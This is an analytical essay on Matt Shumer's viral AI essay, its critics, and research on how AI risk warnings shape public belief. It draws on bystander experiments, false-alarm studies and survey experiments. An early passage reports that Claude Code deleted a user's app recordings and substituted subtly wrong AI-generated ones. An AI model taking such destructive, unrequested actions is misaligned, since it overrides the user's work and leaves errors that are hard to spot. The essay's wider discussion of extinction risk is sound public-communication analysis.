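Most of Shumer's evidence is his own experience, which readers can't check. Marcus complained in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that Shumer gave no data showing that AI can write complex apps without errors. Marcus also pointed out that Shumer cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they use a 50% success rate. He offered as a counterexample the experience of the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted the recordings of English sounds in her app and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong.

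Marcus also brought up a 2025 METR experiment in which sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They used the tools of early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how fast Shumer was a year later, but it is a good reason not to rely on anyone's impression of their own speed.

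Shumer's experience was not unusual, however. Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) describes something close to an existential crisis among software engineers that month. Marcus conceded that something had changed and that people could now leave the newest systems alone for longer. He quoted a friend, a skilled programmer, who recognised Shumer's account but added "sometimes" to it. The friend thought that systems that are nearly always right are more dangerous because people stop checking them.

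Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, accepts everything Shumer said about programming but denies that other work will follow so soon. He argues that code comes with automatic tests. Bad code often fails to run at all, and an AI agent can detect this by itself and try again. Companies can also train models on millions of such attempts. Nothing comparable exists for a legal brief or a treatment plan. Kahn still expected AI to transform office work by 2029, and disputed only how quickly and completely it would do so.

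Kahn overstates one piece of his evidence when he concludes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, that an automatic grader might be wrong in a third of cases. GDPval's grader agreed with human experts about the quality of AI's work 66% of the time, but the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so most of the grader's disagreements may come from tasks having no single right answer. His larger point still holds, because a company that can't say what good work looks like can't safely automate the checking.

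In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón objected to Shumer's comparison of AI with Covid. The virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas people have to buy AI, approve it and accept liability for it, all of which takes time. The comparison is also selective, because a warning that most people think is overblown may be overblown. Shumer chose February 2020, when the worried minority was right, but people who worried in 2009 that swine flu would shut down the world were just as isolated and turned out to be wrong.

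### Shumer's interests and his replies

Shumer runs an AI company and invests in others. His essay tells readers to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT and to follow him on X for advice about which model is best. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes a journalist at the conservative Daily Wire who mocked Shumer for selling AI tools while warning that the only escape is to buy AI tools. The criticism is a little unfair, because the essay recommends other companies' products and never tells anyone to buy his own, HyperWrite. But he still gains if more people decide they need AI tools.

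His record is a more serious problem. In September 2024 he released Reflection 70B, calling it the best freely available model in the world. Independent testers could not reproduce his scores, and some found signs that the version he offered online was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024) reports that he had also invested in the company that supplied the training data, without disclosing it at the release. He apologised and said he had got ahead of himself. The head of the data company admitted that he could not reproduce the scores either. None of this proves fraud, as some people alleged at the time.

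The episode matters most for the claims in the essay that readers can't check. When Shumer says the apps AI builds for him are "usually perfect", readers have only his word, as they did with the scores in 2024. But they can look up OpenAI's sentence and METR's measurements for themselves.

Critics also dismissed the essay because Shumer had used AI to write it. He replied that the thoughts were entirely his own and that AI had helped him organise them. He had given the model articles he admired, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and had it interview him. The first round of questions took more than an hour. Three people then read his drafts. He argued that if the essay reached millions of people, it was clearly good enough. Megan McArdle of the Washington Post went further, saying that if "word salad" from an AI could persuade so many people, AI would probably be very disruptive.

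McArdle has a point about persuasive writing, but a text can spread widely and still be wrong about the future of medicine. Shumer's account of how he wrote his essay also fits badly with his argument. In the essay, he describes telling the AI what he wants and walking away. But to write it, he supplied the ideas, answered questions at length and asked other people to check the result, so the AI was helping a person who stayed in charge.

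Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, objected mainly to the effect of Shumer's essay on readers. They called it irresponsible because its opening about a deadly pandemic was bound to frighten people, and frightened people press politicians to restrict AI. They also thought Shumer contradicted himself by saying that a few hundred researchers shape the future while showing that anyone can now build an app. The two claims are compatible, since using a technology doesn't let people decide how powerful the next version will be. Chilson and Frazier both work with the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, so they had a policy position to defend.

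Shumer wrote in reply that he had not meant to scare anyone, and that people in AI had a duty to share what they saw "even if there's a small chance" that things would turn out as he expected. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* quotes him as putting the chance at 20% and saying that even at those odds, people deserved time to prepare. This argument is much better than the essay's, because a one-in-five chance of losing one's career justifies saving some money and learning new tools. But in the essay he had written that "we're not making predictions" and had ended with a list of things he knew. Far fewer people are likely to have seen the correction than the essay.

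### How its claims have held up

Shumer was right that AI was not about to stall, and he was too cautious about the length of tasks it would be able to do. According to SeanZoR's summary, Shumer started from METR's figure of nearly five hours in November 2025 and expected AI to work independently for days within a year, for weeks within two years and on month-long projects within three. This roughly matches a doubling every seven months, which would turn five hours into about 16 hours (two working days) after one year, 54 hours (seven working days) after two and 177 hours (a working month) after three. He also said the doubling time might be falling to four months, which would give 40 hours after one year. In November 2026, Faisal reported that the best models could complete tasks of about a working week.

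However, the idea of AI working alone for days comes from a common misreading of METR's chart. The chart's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, and models do much worse on open-ended work and on tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen. This supports Kahn's argument that the progress seen in coding reaches other fields later.

Shumer was wrong about reliability. He told readers that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, they could be almost certain that it would do that task nearly perfectly in six months. As a rough check, OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents doubled their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but still failed at more than half of them.

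The claim about AI building AI was premature in February, when OpenAI's new model did no better than the previous one on tests of research engineering. Since then, AI has taken over much more of the work at Anthropic, and progress there has sped up, but neither change establishes a self-sustaining loop. Amodei's forecast, which Shumer quoted, extends to 2027 or 2028.

It is too early to judge the warning about jobs, which had a horizon of up to five years. The Covid comparison has held up less well, because it implied sudden change. Offices had closed three weeks after February 2020, but months after Shumer's essay, many more people were using AI at work and most of them still had their jobs.

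A non-specialist who believed the whole essay in February would therefore have understood the pace of AI progress better than someone who dismissed it, but would have had a less accurate idea of how much AI could do alone.

### Other people's calm

Shumer admits that before the essay he gave friends a polite "cocktail-party version" of his views because the honest one made him sound as if he had lost his mind. Psychologists have studied this kind of hesitation since the 1960s. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968) reports the classic experiment.

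Male students at Columbia University sat in a small room and filled in a questionnaire. After a few minutes, smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror for six minutes, by which time the smoke made it hard to see. They compared three situations:

| Who was in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) reported the smoke |
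| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) reported it |
| Three students, none of them actors | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each of three students had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in $1 - 0.25^3$, or about 98%, of groups. So being together made the students much less likely to act, although none had special knowledge. Each tried to appear calm while checking whether the others were worried, so they all saw only calm faces.

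Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, applied this to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that the students mostly feared looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, yet people leave when it rings. In his view, they leave because the alarm makes it known to everyone that leaving is acceptable. He predicted that no event would do the same for artificial general intelligence. People who planned to wait for a clear sign would therefore wait until it was too late, because each sign would be ambiguous and everyone would see everyone else doing nothing.

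Some later events fit this prediction. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a page of answers about AI risk, lists achievements that people once expected to signal the arrival of general AI, such as winning at chess and Go or creating art. AI has since achieved them without general agreement that something decisive had happened. The page suggests a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as another possible alarm. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and the next month reporters were asking whether progress had stalled.

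Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubted that fear of embarrassment explains most of the inaction, since a student might sincerely conclude from the others' calm that the smoke was harmless. She also doubted that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In real buildings, people often ignore them and look for other signs, such as a smell or an instruction from staff. If alarms are less powerful and less necessary than he thought, groups can also come to act on a danger as evidence accumulates and a few people speak plainly, which makes it easier for others to follow.

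The smoke experiment gives Grace some support. The students who stayed told the experimenters afterwards that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Some thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. They may have been hiding their embarrassment, but their answers fit an honest mistake at least as well. The difference matters to anyone who wants to warn the public, because people who have concluded that there is no danger need evidence, rather than the permission to worry that people who fear ridicule need.

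The effect also depends on the kind of emergency. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, describes a study of security-camera footage of street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and this was most likely when many people were present. Peter Fischer and colleagues, who combined decades of bystander experiments in 2011, likewise found that other people's presence is less of a deterrent to helping when the danger is obvious. News that an AI has helped to build its successor is more like smoke from a vent than a street fight, because most readers can't tell whether it is dangerous.

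By 2026 the American public no longer appeared calm about AI. Most people told pollsters that it was moving too fast, and they could learn from news of those polls that others agreed. The pressure to appear calm may have been stronger inside the industry. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 warning, Yudkowsky writes that when his friends told people outside the field about the risk of an AI causing human extinction, those people responded that maybe nobody should build such an AI. He thought this was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

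### Repeated warnings

Another explanation is that people have heard similar claims before. In October 2017 a reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* objected on the forum MetaFilter that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than they had been alive. People have also heard earlier warnings about danger. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have cited the episode ever since.

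The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz showed that a false alarm can weaken people's response to the next one. In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), he told people to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he announced another, they showed weaker physical signs of fear.

Results from outside the laboratory conflict. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, even after accounting for other differences between places. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

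False alarms do not always make people ignore later warnings. In a study published in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States about tornado warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents believed the warnings were more accurate than that. The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people on the Carolina coast who faced two hurricanes in 1996, and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little influence on whether they left for the second.

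Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which are hard to misreport, but could not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. The surveys asked about behaviour directly, but people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Both sets of findings could be right if a single false alarm does little harm and a high false-alarm rate over many years does more.

How far any of this applies to AI is uncertain. A tornado warning lasts less than an hour, and then everyone knows whether the tornado came. Shumer gave his forecast up to five years, and many warnings about extinction have no date, so there is no moment when the public learns that they were false. People can also tell a July storm from a September one, but they may treat warnings about deceptive text, lost jobs and human extinction as one prediction that keeps failing.

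In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that sometimes proved unnecessary. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. They followed it more, and made better decisions, when the forecast included the probability of frost. Someone told there is a 20% chance of frost doesn't feel deceived by a mild night. Shumer's later remark about a 20% chance would have protected him in the same way if he had put it in the essay.

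### Messengers with something to sell

Many people dismiss a warning without weighing it because they distrust whoever gives it. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read the same articles, on subjects such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible, but named either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy author. A net of about 23% of students moved towards the article's position when the named author was trustworthy, compared with about 7% when the author was untrustworthy. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

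Something similar may happen with essays like Shumer's. Readers don't forget a warning just because they know its author has something to gain. Nahman, in *#256*, describes reading Shumer's essay in bed with her chest tightening, before she learned that he had exaggerated the performance of his own model. A writer at Tangle, a political newsletter, knew that Shumer had an incentive to promote AI and had used AI to write the piece, but said that it still got his attention.

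The charge that warnings are marketing extends to AI companies as well as individual sellers. When the head of an AI company says its technology could end the world, investors hear that the technology is extremely powerful. If the government responds with expensive rules, a large company can afford them more easily than a new competitor. By September 2026 most Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people were ready to believe the charge.

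Speakers are more convincing when they argue against their own interests. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams attributed statements about the courts to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that courts should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. An AI executive who calls for a slowdown seems to be in the same position as the criminal who wants more powerful courts. But the executive gains credibility this way only if the audience believes that the warning could hurt the executive's interests, and people who think fear helps sell AI will take it for advertising.

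Some people who warn about AI have made clear sacrifices. Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, believing he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them back. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers without worrying about the effect on the company. Such sacrifices are good evidence that people mean what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since people also give up careers for mistaken beliefs.

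### What each messenger could credibly say

AI researchers have sometimes favored reassuring the public over warning it. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Most members doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control was likely. They were concerned that the public might overreact to such ideas, and suggested explaining to people outside the field why scientists were comfortable. They also recommended more research on how to keep complex systems from behaving unexpectedly.

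The panel could speak with authority about the AI of 2009, which was nowhere near designing its successor, but it had much less basis for reassuring the public about the following decades. Experts who agree to reassure the public can also have the same effect as the two actors in the smoke-filled room, even if, unlike the actors, they believe what they say.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of the leading laboratories. The signatories could credibly say that they took the risk seriously, which probably made it less embarrassing for others to do so. The statement comes closer than most to what Yudkowsky meant by a fire alarm. But it contained no probability, date or evidence, and its most famous signatories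 went back to building the technology, so a sceptic could reasonably question whether they believed it.

The many signatories from universities are harder to dismiss as people with something to sell. In a survey that Grace and colleagues ran later in 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median probability of 5% that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Most of them were not using the claim to raise money. Nobody has a tested method for estimating such a probability, so the survey is better evidence of widespread concern than of the size of the risk.

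By 2026 the warnings concerned the pace of development. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and on 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

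Unlike almost everyone outside Anthropic, Amodei knew what its unreleased models could do, but he also ran the company, which had filed to sell shares to the public. A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires little of a company until the others agree, whereas letting in evaluators means giving something up immediately and provides the public with a source other than the company. How much the public learns from evaluators depends on what they are allowed to publish; Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report that autumn.

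A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, so his warning was not a sales pitch. He could credibly say that he had worked inside a leading laboratory and found the danger serious enough to leave. But working there did not give him a way to calculate the chance of extinction, and colleagues who had seen the same models stayed.

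Reactions to his resignation differed even among people who shared his concern. Josh of Arc (2026), in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*, thought public opinion was beginning to move. The writer Claire Berlinski, responding to his essay, saw only "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress. A week later, most Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos said they had followed the calls for a slowdown, so she underestimated how many people were paying attention, at least to that month's warnings as a whole. She may have been more accurate about politics, since candidates who changed their position on AI in that autumn's midterm campaigns did so mainly over data centres.

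## What experiments show about headlines and warnings

Experiments can test whether headlines and warnings make people more worried about AI, which polls can't establish. Researchers randomly choose who reads a warning, so if the two groups' later answers differ by more than luck could explain, the warning must have caused the difference. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that only 12.4% used survey experiments. They also found almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence.

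A message can make people's beliefs more accurate, make them more concerned, or lead them to act. These effects can occur separately, though writers often treat them as one. A reader who learns that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and concludes that the company no longer needs programmers, has become more concerned but less accurate. Another reader might understand the figure correctly and worry about it, but never act.

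### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Critics of extinction warnings say that speculation about the future distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 on 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

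Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between the three groups.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the critics were right, the same headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms:

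| What people rated about immediate harms | Month | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | No |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Just short of it |
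| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | No |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | No |

Only the 0.42-point drop in May fits the critics' prediction, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample. In June, people in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

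This is good evidence that readers don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a respondent can rate both dangers highly, while a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

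### Longer messages have larger effects

A single sentence about AI hardly changes public support for developing it. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, told some Americans that, according to some people, AI "could spell the end of humanity", and told others that it could solve many of the world's problems. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read the negative sentence, 59% among those who read the positive one, and 58% among those who read neither.

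Reading a whole article has a larger effect. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University surveyed about 3,000 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, others read one on its risks, and a control group read only a short definition. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The positive article raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the negative one lowered it by 0.80. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive article did not reduce it.

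The same articles would probably have smaller effects in ordinary life. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skim, so the remaining readers were likely more attentive than the control group. They were certainly more attentive than someone scrolling through the news. People also usually see both hopeful and alarming articles in the same week, and the effects may partly cancel out.

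*Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes* reports an online experiment in which people read news that covered both the benefits and the risks of AI. Readers perceived greater risks, but not greater benefits, when the news placed AI's effects in the near future instead of the distant future. A laboratory that announces fast progress may therefore worry people even if it mentions benefits as often as dangers.

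There is less evidence from other countries. In a German experiment, 862 people read a news-style article about AI. Those who read a version stressing progress trusted AI more than those who read one stressing risk.

These results don't mean that readers understood AI any better. The two American articles moved people in opposite directions from the control group, so whatever the truth is, at least one article must have moved its readers further from it on average.

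### Studies without a control group

Much of the research on extinction warnings compares the same people's answers before and after they see a message. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Georgiadis, 2023) reports ten such surveys, run for the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of these risks. Each survey had 50 participants from the United States or the Netherlands, who read a news article or watched a video about the danger. On average, they put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at 13.5% before and 20.3% afterwards. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

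Georgiadis also asked people to list the most likely causes of extinction. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of participants moved AI up their list or added it.

Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of this the messages caused. People can easily guess what the researchers expect when they answer a question about extinction, watch a video about AI causing extinction, and then get the same question again. Georgiadis also counted people as affected if their estimate rose, but as unaffected if it fell or stayed the same. Slightly inconsistent answers alone could therefore make many people look as if the message had worked. The average of 20.3% doesn't have this flaw, because it includes the people whose estimates fell.

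The Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, covered more articles and videos and added a ten-point scale of concern, but kept the before-and-after design. The organisation wants such messages to work, so there is another reason to include a control group.

Even when people become more worried, their specific beliefs may not change. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They checked that everyone had understood the text, and compared their answers before and after reading. Readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The evidence for the first change was very strong, with the data about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they had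 not.

But the researchers found no clear evidence that the same readers had become more likely to expect people to lose control of AI. They also found evidence that readers' expectations about AI replacing human workers changed little or not at all. The result on control is uncertain, partly because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after, which makes a real change harder to detect. Still, it is surprising that people who had just read about catastrophe seem to have formed a worse opinion of AI in general without adopting the particular belief that would justify it.

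### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

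Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report on 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

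People also became more confident in their answers, and those who had known little gained the most confidence. If Soares is right about the danger, the event did what public education should do. But the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a median of 5%, although their question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. If they are closer to the truth, the audience left both more mistaken and more confident. The audience survey can't show which is the case, because nobody knows the right answer.

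The increase itself is also uncertain. The audience had chosen to attend a lecture on human extinction, only about half completed both surveys, and the speaker helped write the paper.

Arguments may have less effect on people who already know the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a randomized test in which 111 AI experts each read one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. The experts' beliefs did not change significantly, but with fewer than 30 experts per text on average, the test could have detected only a large effect.

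### Whether fear leads to action

Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers in 2015 and found that frightening messages generally changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Some campaigners worry that people will look away if they are frightened and can't do anything about it. The messages did work better when they also told people what they could do, but they did not backfire when they left this out. Psychologists have studied such messages mostly through health warnings, which may be a favourable case, because a smoker can stop smoking but someone who reads that AI is building its successor has no equally obvious next step.

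The closest test on AI comes from Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, which she summarises in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic AI risks. One article covered only the dangers, another took a hopeful view of efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

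The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. After reading it, 9% gave the risk of extinction the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant. The forum where she posted her results nevertheless displayed an automatically generated summary claiming that hope creates greater support for regulation.

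People who read the frightening or the hopeful article were also more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks, so fear did not seem to make people avoid the subject. But the effects were small, and saying that one will read more about AI takes little effort. Johanna advises caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so something else in the text, such as a more convincing example, could explain the differences. For instance, readers found the frightening article less credible.

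Hoes and Gilardi came closer to measuring action by asking participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't report results for that question.

Campaigners may mobilise more people by warning about ordinary harms than about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They support this with a test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Their argument fits the finding that people consider immediate harms more likely. However, the authors want the public to mobilise, and a message test measures only how people respond to wording.

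Their advice also has a drawback for anyone worried mainly about recursive self-improvement. A voter who turns against AI because of lost jobs may demand retraining or unemployment benefits, neither of which affects how laboratories build their next models.

### Explaining how AI works

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people who knew less about AI tended to be more willing to use it. They seemed to find it magical, even though they considered it less capable and were more afraid of it. This suggests that explaining AI could make people less afraid of it, but also less enthusiastic, because it would seem less magical. But most of this evidence compares people who already differed in how much they knew, and they may have differed in other ways too.

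*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment that taught people about AI directly, by having 141 people play a language model going through training while a control group of 133 did another activity. Afterwards the first group rated their own AI literacy higher, averaging 55.2 points compared with 51.4. Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points in the first group and 0.37 in the control group. Both activities mentioned AI's limitations, which could explain why the two groups lost similar amounts of trust. If so, learning how training works added little to the effect of hearing that AI makes mistakes.

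The Rutgers survey showed how unreliable people's ratings of their own knowledge can be, so the gain in literacy also needs a better test.

Warnings can lower people's trust in AI without making them better at spotting its wrong answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment on people who look for health information, some of whom were told about the risks of relying on a language model. This information reduced their general trust in such models by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and information specific to health reduced it further. Overall, people did not become more confident about when to rely on AI. Those who scored well on a test of AI literacy did gain confidence, but those who scored badly lost more trust and did not become more confident.

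A short warning can be more useful if it describes one specific danger. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans in total talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some saw a brief warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Their beliefs changed 48% less than those of people who saw no warning (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The warning did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI as a whole.

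This is a large effect for a few sentences, though the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The warning made people harder to persuade, but not necessarily more accurate. If the chatbot had been right about something, a person who resisted it would have stayed wrong.

The clearest improvements in accuracy come from the Covid-19 experiments, where instructions helped people estimate exponential growth. The AI experiments have mostly measured attitudes, trust or estimates of unknowable risks, none of which researchers can mark as right or wrong.

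### Expert agreement and demonstrations

Telling people how much experts agree can correct their impression of what experts believe. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published an experiment on climate change with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Their estimates of scientific agreement became much more accurate, but they worried only slightly more and were no more supportive of public action.

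Researchers can't simply copy that message for the pace of AI, because specialists disagree about how fast AI is advancing. An honest account of the disagreement might lead one reader to prepare for several outcomes and another to ignore all the specialists. Who delivers the message may not matter much. In an experiment on communicating AI's environmental effects, it made little difference whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist.

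Seeing a capable system at work might be more persuasive than any argument about it. Heavy users are more optimistic, but they chose to use AI, so their optimism can't settle this. In the German researchers' second experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot instead of reading an article. But these were different people from those in the first experiment, and talking to a chatbot about science is very different from watching an agent finish a week's worth of programming. A better test would randomly assign some people to watch an agent do such a task and others to read an accurate description of it, then ask both groups what the agent could and couldn't do.

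### Testing the claim that AI builds itself

None of these experiments isolated the claim that AI builds itself. Some of the texts about catastrophic risk may have mentioned it, but they combined several dangers, so nobody can tell which one affected readers. The test on AI experts probably came closest, because Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* forecasts that automated AI research will lead to an intelligence explosion. But the participants were specialists, and the reading had no significant effect on them.

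An experiment on the public would be easy to run, and unlike studies of extinction risk, it could ask some questions with known answers. Researchers could show one group OpenAI's sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex creating itself and another group the next sentence, about a team using the model, then ask both groups who had decided what to build and who had checked the results. They could ask again a month later to see whether the effect lasted. The most common weakness of this research is that it doesn't check this. Georgiadis, for example, did not measure how long the effects of her articles and videos lasted. A random sample of the population would also be better than volunteers from a paid website.

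It is hard to predict whether the two sentences would give readers different ideas of what happened. They might not, since Hou and colleagues found that anthropomorphic wording had little immediate effect on readers' opinions. But the paired texts in that study differed only in wording, while OpenAI's first sentence also leaves out the engineers. Readers who never learn that engineers were involved have no reason to think that engineers chose the goals.
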